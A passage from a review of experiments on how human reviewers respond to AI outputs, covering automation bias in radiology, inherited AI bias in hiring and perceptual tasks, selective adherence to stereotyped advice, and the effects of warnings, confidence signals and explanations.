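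*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system and assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. The system's suggested category was correct for the first ten images, which made the system seem reliable, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary tests.

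*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these percentages to practice because the study used no real AI system and the suggestions had a 30% error rate. The comparison with correct suggestions has the same weakness as in the Pakistani trial, since it does not show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own.

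The later study *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) filled both gaps by using a commercial AI product and its own mistakes. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, first read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. The median share of the missed cancers that readers caught fell from 71% (about ten of the 14) without AI to 39% (between five and six) with it.

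False alarms had no such effect. Readers correctly cleared 21% of those healthy women without AI and 39% with it. Their images evidently look suspicious to people as well as to software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which the AI marked three areas with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers flagged a healthy area without AI, but only two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured them.

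Of the two kinds of error linked to automation bias, these readers made more errors of omission with AI but not more errors of commission. The order of the sessions could also explain this result. Everyone read without AI first, and if the readers had become less inclined to recall women by the second session, sensitivity would have fallen and correct clearances would have risen in the same way. The eye-tracking data give some support to automation bias, since readers looked at fewer points per second in the cancers the AI had missed, but the drop was slight, from 0.47 to 0.44. The researchers call it a pilot study and want their results to inform the design of larger studies.

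When an AI system is right in most cases, its help on those cases can outweigh even a large loss of reviewer accuracy on the cases it gets wrong. In a 2025 study publicised by RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women and detected cancer more accurately with AI than without. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), Pesapane points to another study, which appeared a week after the eye-tracking results, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists.

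### Reviewers who reject good advice

Reviewers often don't get even that benefit. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. They also showed the radiologists an AI model's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Many lung and heart conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

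The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history did improve accuracy, bringing their estimates 4% closer to the expert opinion. High-confidence predictions that a condition was absent improved the radiologists' answers, while uncertain predictions made them worse. The AI's predictions also made answers worse when the radiologist was already confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong.

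Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a formula for how a person combines two pieces of evidence:

log *O*<sub>final</sub> = *b* log *L*<sub>AI</sub> + *d* log *O*<sub>own</sub>.

*O*<sub>own</sub> is the odds that the patient has the condition, judged from the radiologist's own information, and *O*<sub>final</sub> is the odds after seeing the AI's prediction. *L*<sub>AI</sub> measures how strongly that prediction points to the condition. In ideal reasoning, *b* and *d* are both 1, and *L*<sub>AI</sub> counts only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. The data fitted best with *b* smaller than *d*, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

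A hypothetical case shows how these mistakes combine. A radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having a condition, or odds of 1 to 4. Taken by itself, the AI's prediction is nine times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it. If the prediction reflects something she missed, she should multiply her odds by nine, which gives 69%. If it mostly reflects a shadow she had already considered, she should multiply by less, perhaps by two, which gives 33%. Instead, she treats both cases alike and gives the AI half its proper weight (*b* = 0.5). She therefore multiplies her odds by three, the square root of nine, and arrives at 43%, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second. If she orders more tests whenever her estimate is above 40%, she will order them in both cases, although in the second she would have rightly skipped them without the AI.

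Giving the AI's prediction too little weight could not by itself have made a radiologist's decisions worse. Her estimate would still move in the right direction, though not far enough, so any decision that changed would improve. A prediction can make her decision worse when she counts the same evidence twice. Given both mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI.

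The experiment used an academic model published in 2019, and its main results cover two broad groups of abnormalities. But other experiments also found that people make poor use of good advice. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the language model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it, yet physicians with access to it gained very little of that advantage. In an experiment described by MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, professional fact-checkers saw an AI's score for whether a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than the score alone.

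Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people to judge whether tutors had praised students in the right way, with help from a model that was right up to 88% of the time. People with AI did better than people without it, but worse than the AI alone. Those without tutoring experience mostly followed the advice, which made them more accurate when it was correct, while experienced tutors often overrode correct suggestions. If a system is wrong 12% of the time, a reviewer who overturns 10% of its right answers has to catch 73% of its wrong ones to be as accurate as the system alone.

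### How over-reliance and under-reliance can both be true

Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as giving the AI more weight than one's own information across all cases, while Dratsch and Taib looked at what happens when the AI is wrong. A reviewer who generally gives a system too little weight can still follow many of its mistakes, because they cannot tell which outputs are wrong.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the system is right 880 times and wrong 120 times. Before seeing its answers, a reviewer would disagree with 100 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones. He would therefore make 160 errors on his own, 100 by disagreeing with right answers and 60 by making the same mistake as the system. Once he sees the system's answers, he switches to them in half of the disagreements, both when the system is right and when it is wrong.

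The reviewer overrides 50 right outputs, which is under-reliance. He also abandons 30 correct judgments in favour of wrong outputs, which is over-reliance, and never questions the 60 mistakes he shares with the system. This makes 140 errors, fewer than the 160 he makes alone but more than the 120 the system makes alone, the same order that Chen and colleagues found in tutoring. An experimenter who looked only at the wrong outputs would report that he accepted 90 of the 120, while one who looked only at the right outputs would report just the 50 he overrode.

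If this reviewer became more sceptical, he would catch more wrong outputs but make more errors in total, because most of his disagreements are with right answers. If he always accepted the system's output, he would catch none of its errors and make 120 in total. To make fewer than 120, he would have to recognise when he is likely to be right and the system wrong, which he would not learn by trusting it more or less overall.

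*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, reports that clinicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. The same physician may therefore rely too much on the AI in an experiment that shows its diagnosis first, but hold too firmly to their own opinion in one that asks for that opinion first.

### Who misses errors

In the largest of these experiments, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier, in a seemingly unrelated survey, so the task could not have influenced their answers. Sceptics caught more wrong figures and were more accurate, while people who favoured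 automation accepted more errors. Because attitudes cannot be randomly assigned, something else about the sceptics may have made them better at the task.

The experiment randomly varied how much work it took to disagree with a suggestion. When people who flagged an error also had to supply the correct figure, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. A benefits agency may create the same imbalance if it lets staff accept the system's flag with one click but requires a written justification to override it. In the experiment, bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

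The Greek teachers fit the pattern for attitudes. The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were confident with technology, teachers under 51 and teachers with postgraduate degrees, but no clear effect on their counterparts. Some of these estimates overlap, so the differences between groups are less certain than the overall result.

Experience, by contrast, helped radiologists in the mammography experiment but hurt tutors. This is probably partly because the figures for radiologists come from images where the AI's suggestion was wrong, so relying on their own judgment could only help. The tutors used a system that was usually right, so relying on their own judgment hurt their results more than it helped. The sceptics in Beck's experiment might also have done worse with a more accurate system.

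A deployer cannot identify its weaker reviewers from how often they agree with the AI. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) combined four studies of medical diagnosis, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement between clinicians and AI reached 81%, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied greatly from task to task. Two clinicians could each agree with the AI in 81 of 100 cases, but one might have reached the same answers before seeing the AI's, while the other might have changed 20 right answers to wrong ones.

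Campagner and colleagues compared clinicians' decisions before and after they saw the AI's advice. In MRI, the main fault was self-anchoring, or sticking to one's first answer. Their index compares the odds that a clinician kept a wrong answer despite correct advice with the odds that the clinician switched to the correct one. It was 6.9 in MRI, where 1 would mean the two were equally likely. The AI's influence was greatest in X-ray diagnosis. A hospital would need to record clinicians' opinions before showing them the AI's to find out which problem it has.

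### What planted errors and vignettes cannot show

Wrong outputs were far more common in these experiments than most deployers would tolerate. The AI was wrong in three of six recommendations for the Pakistani physicians, 28 of 60 cases for the breast screeners, and every mark the Greek teachers saw. With only a few dozen participants, researchers need many errors to measure how often reviewers catch them. But participants who keep seeing mistakes may grow wary, so the catch rates may overstate how often reviewers would catch errors from accurate systems, and they can't be used directly in the formula for whether review helps.

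Results also depend on the kind of error. A researcher who plants a mistake decides how visible it is, and may put it in an easier case than those where real systems tend to fail. Taib's study avoided this problem by using a product's own errors, although the researchers still chose how many to include. Newer models make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o or the 2019 X-ray model did, so a habit of overriding right answers would do more harm with them.

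Vignette experiments leave out much of a reviewer's normal work. Physicians cannot examine the patient or order tests, and a wrong answer harms nobody. The Greek teachers finished in about seven minutes, and each completed survey earned 50 cents for charity. Reviewers on the job might be more careful because their decisions have real consequences, or less careful because they are tired and have a long queue. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had first read the same X-rays, which is some evidence that they took the task seriously. Experiments this short cannot show whether, over months, reviewers learn a system's weak points or stop looking for them.

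Live studies are beginning to appear. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) gave physicians spoken suggestions during a simulated appointment, and notes that most randomised trials have used static text instead. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot's reports in real consultations. Its researchers checked whether physicians were copying the chatbot's conclusions, and could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had the reports from those of physicians who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show whether the physicians would have caught a dangerous mistake, since researchers cannot plant one in a real patient's report.

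## Experiments on how biased outputs change people's choices

When a system's errors consistently favour one group, a reviewer who follows it keeps harming people outside that group, whereas scattered errors harm different people each time. Each of the biased decisions can look reasonable by itself. Several experiments have measured how much of such a bias passes into people's choices, and whether it persists after they stop using the system.

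### Hiring with a biased system

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the US to screen résumés for 16 occupations. Eight were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and eight poorly paid, such as housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three men to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. ChatGPT had written their work histories, and the researchers used those that a separate panel had rated most alike in quality. Names and memberships of student and heritage associations signalled each man's race. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. Every remaining choice therefore included both qualified candidates from one group and one from the other.

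Participants screened the first set of résumés without AI. They then screened three more sets, in random order, with simulated AI recommendations. The neutral recommendations included one candidate from each group, and the severely biased ones included both candidates from one group and none from the other. To set the moderate level of bias, the researchers ran résumés through three real language models and copied the average rate at which these favoured White candidates. They also reversed the direction of both the moderate and the severe bias to test whether people would follow recommendations that contradicted common stereotypes as readily as ones that matched them.

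The analysis covered 1,526 scenarios. The table gives the estimates for well-paid jobs. In it, "favoured" means that a participant chose both White candidates and only one of the others.

| Recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
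| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

For poorly paid jobs, people went along with severe bias about 85% of the time, again in both directions. Some comparisons for moderate bias were not statistically significant, but all the estimates were in the direction of the AI's bias.

The 90% figure measures agreement with the AI. The effect on candidates was smaller because every participant had to pick three of the four qualified men. Without AI, each of these men had about a 75% chance of an interview. When the AI was severely biased and the job was well paid, that chance rose to about 95% for the favoured group and fell to about 55% for the other. Under moderate bias, it was about 88% for the favoured group and 63% for the other.

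Matching the résumés made any racial preference easy to measure, but it also left participants with no good reason to reject the AI's picks. The experiment therefore cannot show whether they would have followed those picks over a better candidate. They also had little chance to notice the bias. Each participant saw only one severely biased set, and a system that picked two of the four men at random would name two from the same group a third of the time. Most participants may not have known there was a bias to accept, though their choices fit what Wilson told the University of Washington: "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." A recruiter has the same difficulty with any single shortlist but could compare hundreds over a year. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with German and Turkish candidates, in which people relied less on the AI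 when they noticed its bias.

An employer who checked only whether the people invited were qualified would have found nothing wrong, since all of them were. Checking only overall performance would similarly have missed the bias in the experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), where recommendations made users more willing to say yes but left their overall performance unchanged. For example, a reviewer might wrongly reject 15 people in 100 and wrongly accept 5. If a recommendation lowers her threshold so that she wrongly rejects 5 and accepts 15, she still makes 20 errors, but they affect different people. Experts were better than novices at telling cases apart, but their thresholds shifted just as much.

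Some of Wilson's participants took an implicit association test before they saw the résumés, and the rest took it afterwards. The test, of a kind employers use in training on unconscious bias, measured how quickly people paired racial groups with high or low status. Those who took it first chose candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often, for example by preferring Black candidates for well-paid jobs. This result is less certain than the main one, because the order of the tasks had a significant effect that depended on the type of job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. Wilson and colleagues report no significant evidence that the test reduced the AI's influence, although the university's announcement suggests that it did by saying that bias dropped by 13%. The test seems to have moved people away from stereotypes in general, which would help against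 a system that shares the stereotype but not against one biased the other way. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices.

After the task, participants rated the quality and importance of the recommendations. Those who gave high ratings tended to follow the AI more closely, but low ratings did not mean that people ignored it. People who rated the advice as poor still moved about 45 percentage points towards non-White candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI severely favoured those candidates. Those who rated it as unimportant moved by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched the stereotype, but by 49 when the bias contradicted it. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was easier to recognise. A deployer would therefore learn little about the system's influence from staff saying that they paid little attention to it. In an exploratory analysis,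 hiring experience, familiarity with AI in hiring and stated beliefs about race did not help to predict choices.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform, and paid them $8.65 for about 25 minutes. Few could have treated the task as a professional recruiter would, and their choices did not affect anyone's employment. In 15% of the original scenarios, participants chose the unqualified candidate, which suggests that some were hardly reading. Excluding those scenarios does not remove every inattentive choice, and a person who skims the résumés has little besides the recommendation on which to base a decision. Aylin Caliskan, the study's senior author, says that real hiring data are almost impossible to get.

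### After the system is switched off

An employer who discovers such a bias can stop using the system, but staff who have used it may still judge candidates with the same bias. Vicente and Matute (2023) believe their paper, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, gave the first experimental demonstration of people inheriting bias in this way. Their work built on an experiment about mental health emergencies, in which biased recommendations swayed both experts and laypeople.

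Researchers invented a disease and asked participants to diagnose it from squares of 2,500 dark and light cells, which stood for tissue samples. Participants had to judge which colour was more common. For half of them, mostly dark meant ill and mostly light meant healthy, and for the rest the rule was reversed. Everyone practised until they could apply the rule. A simulated AI then labelled 60 samples and got 50 right. It misclassified the other ten, which had 40% dark and 60% light cells and were a little harder to judge than most, but still clear to the eye. None of these ten appeared among the first ten samples, so that participants could develop some trust in the AI before it made errors.

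In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who had the AI's help misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten samples, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't. The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added a phase in which everyone worked without the AI. With the AI, its users got 35% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 6% in the group that never had it. After the researchers removed it, they still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% in the other group. Both groups made almost no mistakes on all other clear samples, which suggests that the AI's users had picked up its particular error rather than become worse at the task as a whole.

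Former users of the AI also showed its bias on samples for which it had never given advice. Five of these new samples were exactly half dark and half light, so no answer was correct. Former users put 58% of the five in the category that the AI's bias favoured, compared with 43% for the other group.

In the third experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without AI, in different orders. Among those who had the AI first, the error rate on the 40/60 samples was 37% with it and 33% without it afterwards, a difference too small to be reliable. Among those who started without the AI, the error rate rose from 7% to 37% once they had it, although Vicente and Matute had expected that practising alone first would protect them. About 81% of all participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

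Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People who have relied on a system may need time to start looking carefully again, in which case their errors should fade as they work alone. Or they may have learned a new rule from the AI's labels. Errors declined slowly in the third experiment and spread to evenly mixed samples, and both results favour learning. If so, some participants may have been reasoning sensibly from a bad source. They had known about the disease for only a few minutes, and when a mostly accurate medical system kept giving the same unexpected answer, they could have inferred an unexplained exception. A doctor with ten years' practice has more experience to weigh against the system's answer. Error rates also varied so much between participants that a minority must have made most of the mistakes, so the 18% average is a poor guide to how any one reviewer will behave.

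In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with 86 medical students, who might take a diagnosis more seriously. Students who had the AI's help misjudged 35% of the 40/60 samples, and still misjudged 26% after it was removed. The control group misjudged 1% in both phases. The AI group sorted 76% of the evenly mixed samples in the direction of the bias, compared with 39% for the control group. Students who made more of the AI's errors also rated it as more helpful and accurate.

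The students also learned from the AI's correct answers. On the other clear samples, those who had used the AI made almost no errors when working alone, while the control group got about 2% wrong. If these figures are right, a 2-point gain on most cases would outweigh a 25-point loss on one kind of case only if that kind made up less than about 7% of the work. But the evidence for the gain is weak, because the statistical test seems to treat every answer as independent, although each student gave many. The loss is large enough to be credible despite this problem.

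None of these participants were told whether their answers were right (this is stated for the medical students), and a lack of feedback would make people more likely to inherit the bias in any setting. A radiologist can unlearn the mistake from biopsy results, but a benefits officer who refuses honest claims usually cannot, because he rarely sees what happens to the people he refuses. The time between the two phases was also very short, so the experiments do not show whether the bias would last until the next morning. The effect has appeared in several samples, but the 2025 study and *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which found that warnings reduced the effect, both came from overlapping teams and used the same task.

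### From biased answers to a biased model and back

Glickman and Sharot (2024) found a similar effect in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using different tasks and 1,401 participants. They also traced a bias as it passed from people to a model and then to other people.

The researchers first showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers used these 5,000 answers to train an image-recognition model, which then answered "sad" for 65% of new groups.

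The model exaggerated the bias because the participants' labels were inconsistent as well as slightly slanted. Suppose that 53 labels in every 100 are "sad" and that the faces give no clue to which ones. A model then does best by always answering "sad", which makes it right 53 times instead of 50. When Glickman and Sharot trained the model on random labels with this slant, it answered "sad" every time. When they used accurate labels and switched just enough of them to create the same slant, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. The participants' labels were right 63% of the time, which put them between these two cases. A model trained on an agency's decisions is therefore more likely to exaggerate a small shared prejudice if the staff often disagree about similar cases than if they are consistent.

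In the last step, 50 new people judged groups of faces on their own and answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of 300 more groups, they gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could then change their answer. They switched about a third of the time when the model disagreed. Even their first answers, which they gave before seeing the model's, drifted from 51% "sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last.

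Glickman and Sharot ran the same sequence with people in place of the model. After seeing the first group's answers, the second group said "sad" 55% of the time, not reliably more often than the first group. People who then worked with these human partners did not become more biased. To find out whether the answers or the AI label made the difference, the researchers told some participants that the model's answers came from another person, and told others that human answers came from an AI.

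| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer after disagreement | Own "sad" answers, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 51% to 61% |
| AI | Human | 17% | 51% to 55% |
| Human | AI | 32% | 49% to 55% |
| Human | Human | 11% | No reliable increase |

The label had the larger effect on whether people gave way in a disagreement. Over time, both the label and the model's stronger bias made people's own answers more biased. Among the Greek teachers who checked exam marks, by contrast, the AI label had a reliable effect only when the mark was too harsh. Judging the faces was harder than checking marks with an answer key, which may have made people more open to the label's influence.

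Glickman and Sharot ran the loop only once and did not train a second model on the last group's answers. The snowball effect they describe is therefore partly an extrapolation, although simulations of retraining lend it some support. People also became less biased when nothing reinforced their bias. The first group's share of "sad" answers fell from 57% in the opening block to 52% in the later ones.

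People also learned from accurate systems. In a second task, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right, then saw an algorithm's answer. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points while they worked with an accurate algorithm. When they worked with one that overstated the percentage by about 25 points, their own estimates rose by about 2 points. In a longer version with a separate group, the increase reached 5 points, a fifth of the algorithm's bias. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the measured influence was equal. Reviewers' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether a system has changed their judgment.

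A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed White men. Participants chose the person most likely to be a financial manager from photographs of six people, looked at some of the generated pictures, and then repeated the task. They chose White men 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterward. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase. The researchers took the second measurement shortly after participants saw the pictures, and did not determine how long any of these effects last.

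If people outside the laboratory are widely inheriting biases from AI models, their errors should look more like the models' errors over time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the biases of human forecasters and language models across categories of question. The correlation between them was 0.87 for the period before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 for the period after, whereas inheritance should have raised it. The mix of questions may also have changed, so this is weak evidence against the laboratory results. The high earlier figure suggests that the models first learned their biases from people. If so, the greater danger may be that a forecaster asks a model for a second opinion and it confirms a bias the forecaster already has.

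### Following advice that fits a stereotype

In these experiments, people's choices shifted in whichever direction the system was biased. Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc instead found that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which they call selective adherence. Their participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

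It is less clear that officials do the same. In a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find the selective pattern. They suggest that officials had recently become more alert to discrimination because of the country's childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused many parents of fraud.

General deference and selective adherence need different corrections. Suppose a system flags 100 claims in each of two groups, and half the flags in each group are wrong. A reviewer who defers equally might accept 30 of the wrong flags in each group, while a selective reviewer might accept 40 in the stereotyped group and 20 in the other. Both accept 60 wrong flags, so counting their overrides would not distinguish them. If the developer halves the number of wrong flags, the first reviewer wrongly refuses 15 people in each group. The second wrongly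 refuses 20 and 10, still twice as many in the stereotyped group. Repairing a biased model can therefore largely repair the decisions if reviewers defer equally. If they adhere selectively, even an unbiased model leads to biased decisions, and the deployer also has to change how its staff respond to the outputs.

The hiring results look more like general deference to the AI. Wilson's participants followed severe bias about as closely when it contradicted the stereotype as when it matched. Those who thought the AI unimportant resisted only bias that matched the stereotype, which is the reverse of selective adherence. The studies' designs may explain the difference. The teacher's file contained evidence against the prediction, so participants had to decide which to believe, and a stereotype could influence that decision. In the hiring study, the candidates were equally qualified, so participants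 had no such conflict to resolve.

*How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?* (Getahun, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results from an experiment in which participants rated candidates for a leadership post in electrical engineering, a field with few women. A high AI score raised their ratings of a candidate's competence and likeability, and a low score reduced them, but high scores helped men more than women. If an AI gave two equally good candidates the same high score, an employer could therefore still favour the man.

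Selective adherence can also corrupt the data that a deployer uses to look for bias. DWP's fairness assessment of its advances model counted a flag as correct when an employee refused the payment. There is no evidence here that DWP's staff were selective, but the example of the two groups shows the effect if they were. Suppose the selective reviewer also accepts all the correct flags. Then 90 of the 100 flags in the stereotyped group would be recorded as correct and 70 in the other, although the true figure is 50 in both. The model would appear to work better for the group that suffers more wrongful refusals. To detect this, the deployer would need someone to re-examine a sample of the refusals without seeing the flag, the first decision or the claimant's group.

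## Experiments on helping reviewers catch more errors

A deployer can try to help its reviewers catch more wrong outputs by warning them, marking doubtful cases or changing which cases they see. Under the review formula, though, the gain can disappear if reviewers become more suspicious and also overturn more right outputs. Useful experiments therefore measure both effects, but not all experiments do.

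### Warnings

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings using the invented disease from their earlier work. The simulated AI again mislabelled one kind of sample every time, and participants then continued without the AI.

In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest got no figure. The second, with 198 people online, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that never had the AI's help.

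| Experiment | Group | Errors on the mislabelled kind, with AI | Errors on the same kind, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Never had AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate rather than the accuracy, but the evidence for this is thin. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ reliably. The only reliable difference between groups came in the second half of the phase with AI, when the "20% wrong" group made fewer errors than the group given no figure. Knowing how often a system is wrong does not tell a reviewer which outputs are wrong, and the students given no figure followed the AI's mistakes most often even though they estimated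 its error rate best, at 22% when the truth was 17%.

The general warning worked in the second experiment, both while participants used the AI and after they stopped. In the third experiment, it made almost no difference while they used the AI. Warned participants got 32% of the mislabelled samples wrong, eight times the rate of people working without the AI. After the AI was removed, warned participants no longer differed reliably from those who had never used it, while unwarned participants still did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably from each other, so the third experiment adds only modest support for the idea that a warning prevents bias inheritance.

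Warned participants did about as well as unwarned ones on the samples that the AI labelled correctly. However, most people could sort those samples without help, so someone who distrusted the AI would look again and reach the same answer. Doubting the AI could cause more errors when a reviewer needs its help. Vicente and Matute cite another experiment in which a warning about bias made people less willing to trust a fair model. The hiring experiment alerted people in advance with an implicit association test instead, which did not clearly weaken the AI's influence.

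### Signals about individual cases

A confidence signal can direct a reviewer's attention to doubtful cases, whereas a warning is the same for every case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi's team gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw a numerical rating and a traffic light beside each recommendation, plus a notice of ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

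The rating was the average confidence of three language models. The trial's registered plan was to use Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and to show a red light if their average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, a green light only if it reached 100%, and an orange light in between.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases. If the signal had no effect on the three correct recommendations, the gain on the three flawed ones was about 15 points. If red or orange lights made physicians doubt correct recommendations, the gain on the flawed ones was larger but was partly offset by losses on the correct ones. The abstract doesn't report the two groups separately, so the size of any such loss is unknown. The trial also can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the accuracy notice.

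The signal fails when the models share an error. Suppose ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 85%. If a researcher plants a wrong diagnosis and the three models rate the recommendation at 40%, 50% and 60%, the light turns red. But if ChatGPT itself mistakes a rare disease for a common one that looks similar, and the three models make the same mistake, they might rate the recommendation at 90%, 94% and 95%. The light would turn orange, as it would for many correct recommendations. If all three gave 100%, it would turn green, and a physician who had doubts might dismiss those doubts.

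The trial did not test this weakness well, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. One of the planned raters was the model that wrote the recommendations. It may detect a mistake that someone else inserted, but it is a poor independent check on its own mistakes. Models from other companies help only partly, given that Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two such models.

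Even a good signal is harder to use when errors are rare. Suppose the light turns red for 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, about seven in eight red lights correctly flag an error. If only 2% are wrong, that share falls to one in eight, and physicians may learn to ignore the light.

### Explanations

Much research has gone into showing reviewers why a system gave its answer. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested such explanations with clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states. Some of the AI predictions came with images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model. Diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points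 when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Explanations did not prevent this harm, even though the images showed the biased models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Other studies have had similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed the result. In a typical case, described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone,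 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and an explanation. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance.

Explanations may help people who can find out afterwards whether the AI was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis and found that only ten included conditions where participants learned the correct answers. When participants got explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When participants got both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do 0.30 better, although the range of plausible values included zero. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies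 may explain the difference. Benefits officers, for example, rarely get such feedback.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested explanations meant to make decisions fairer rather than more accurate in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to grant or deny parole in cases based on real criminal records, altered so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. Participants decided alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of simulated numbers presented as the AI's racial bias. The recommendations were right exactly half the time.

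Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% whether participants worked alone, with the AI, or with the AI and the chart. Participants agreed with the AI about as often with the chart as without it, and found the version with the chart harder to use. But the average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for White candidates fell from 27 percentage points when participants worked alone to 17 with the AI and 11 with the AI and the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced bias.

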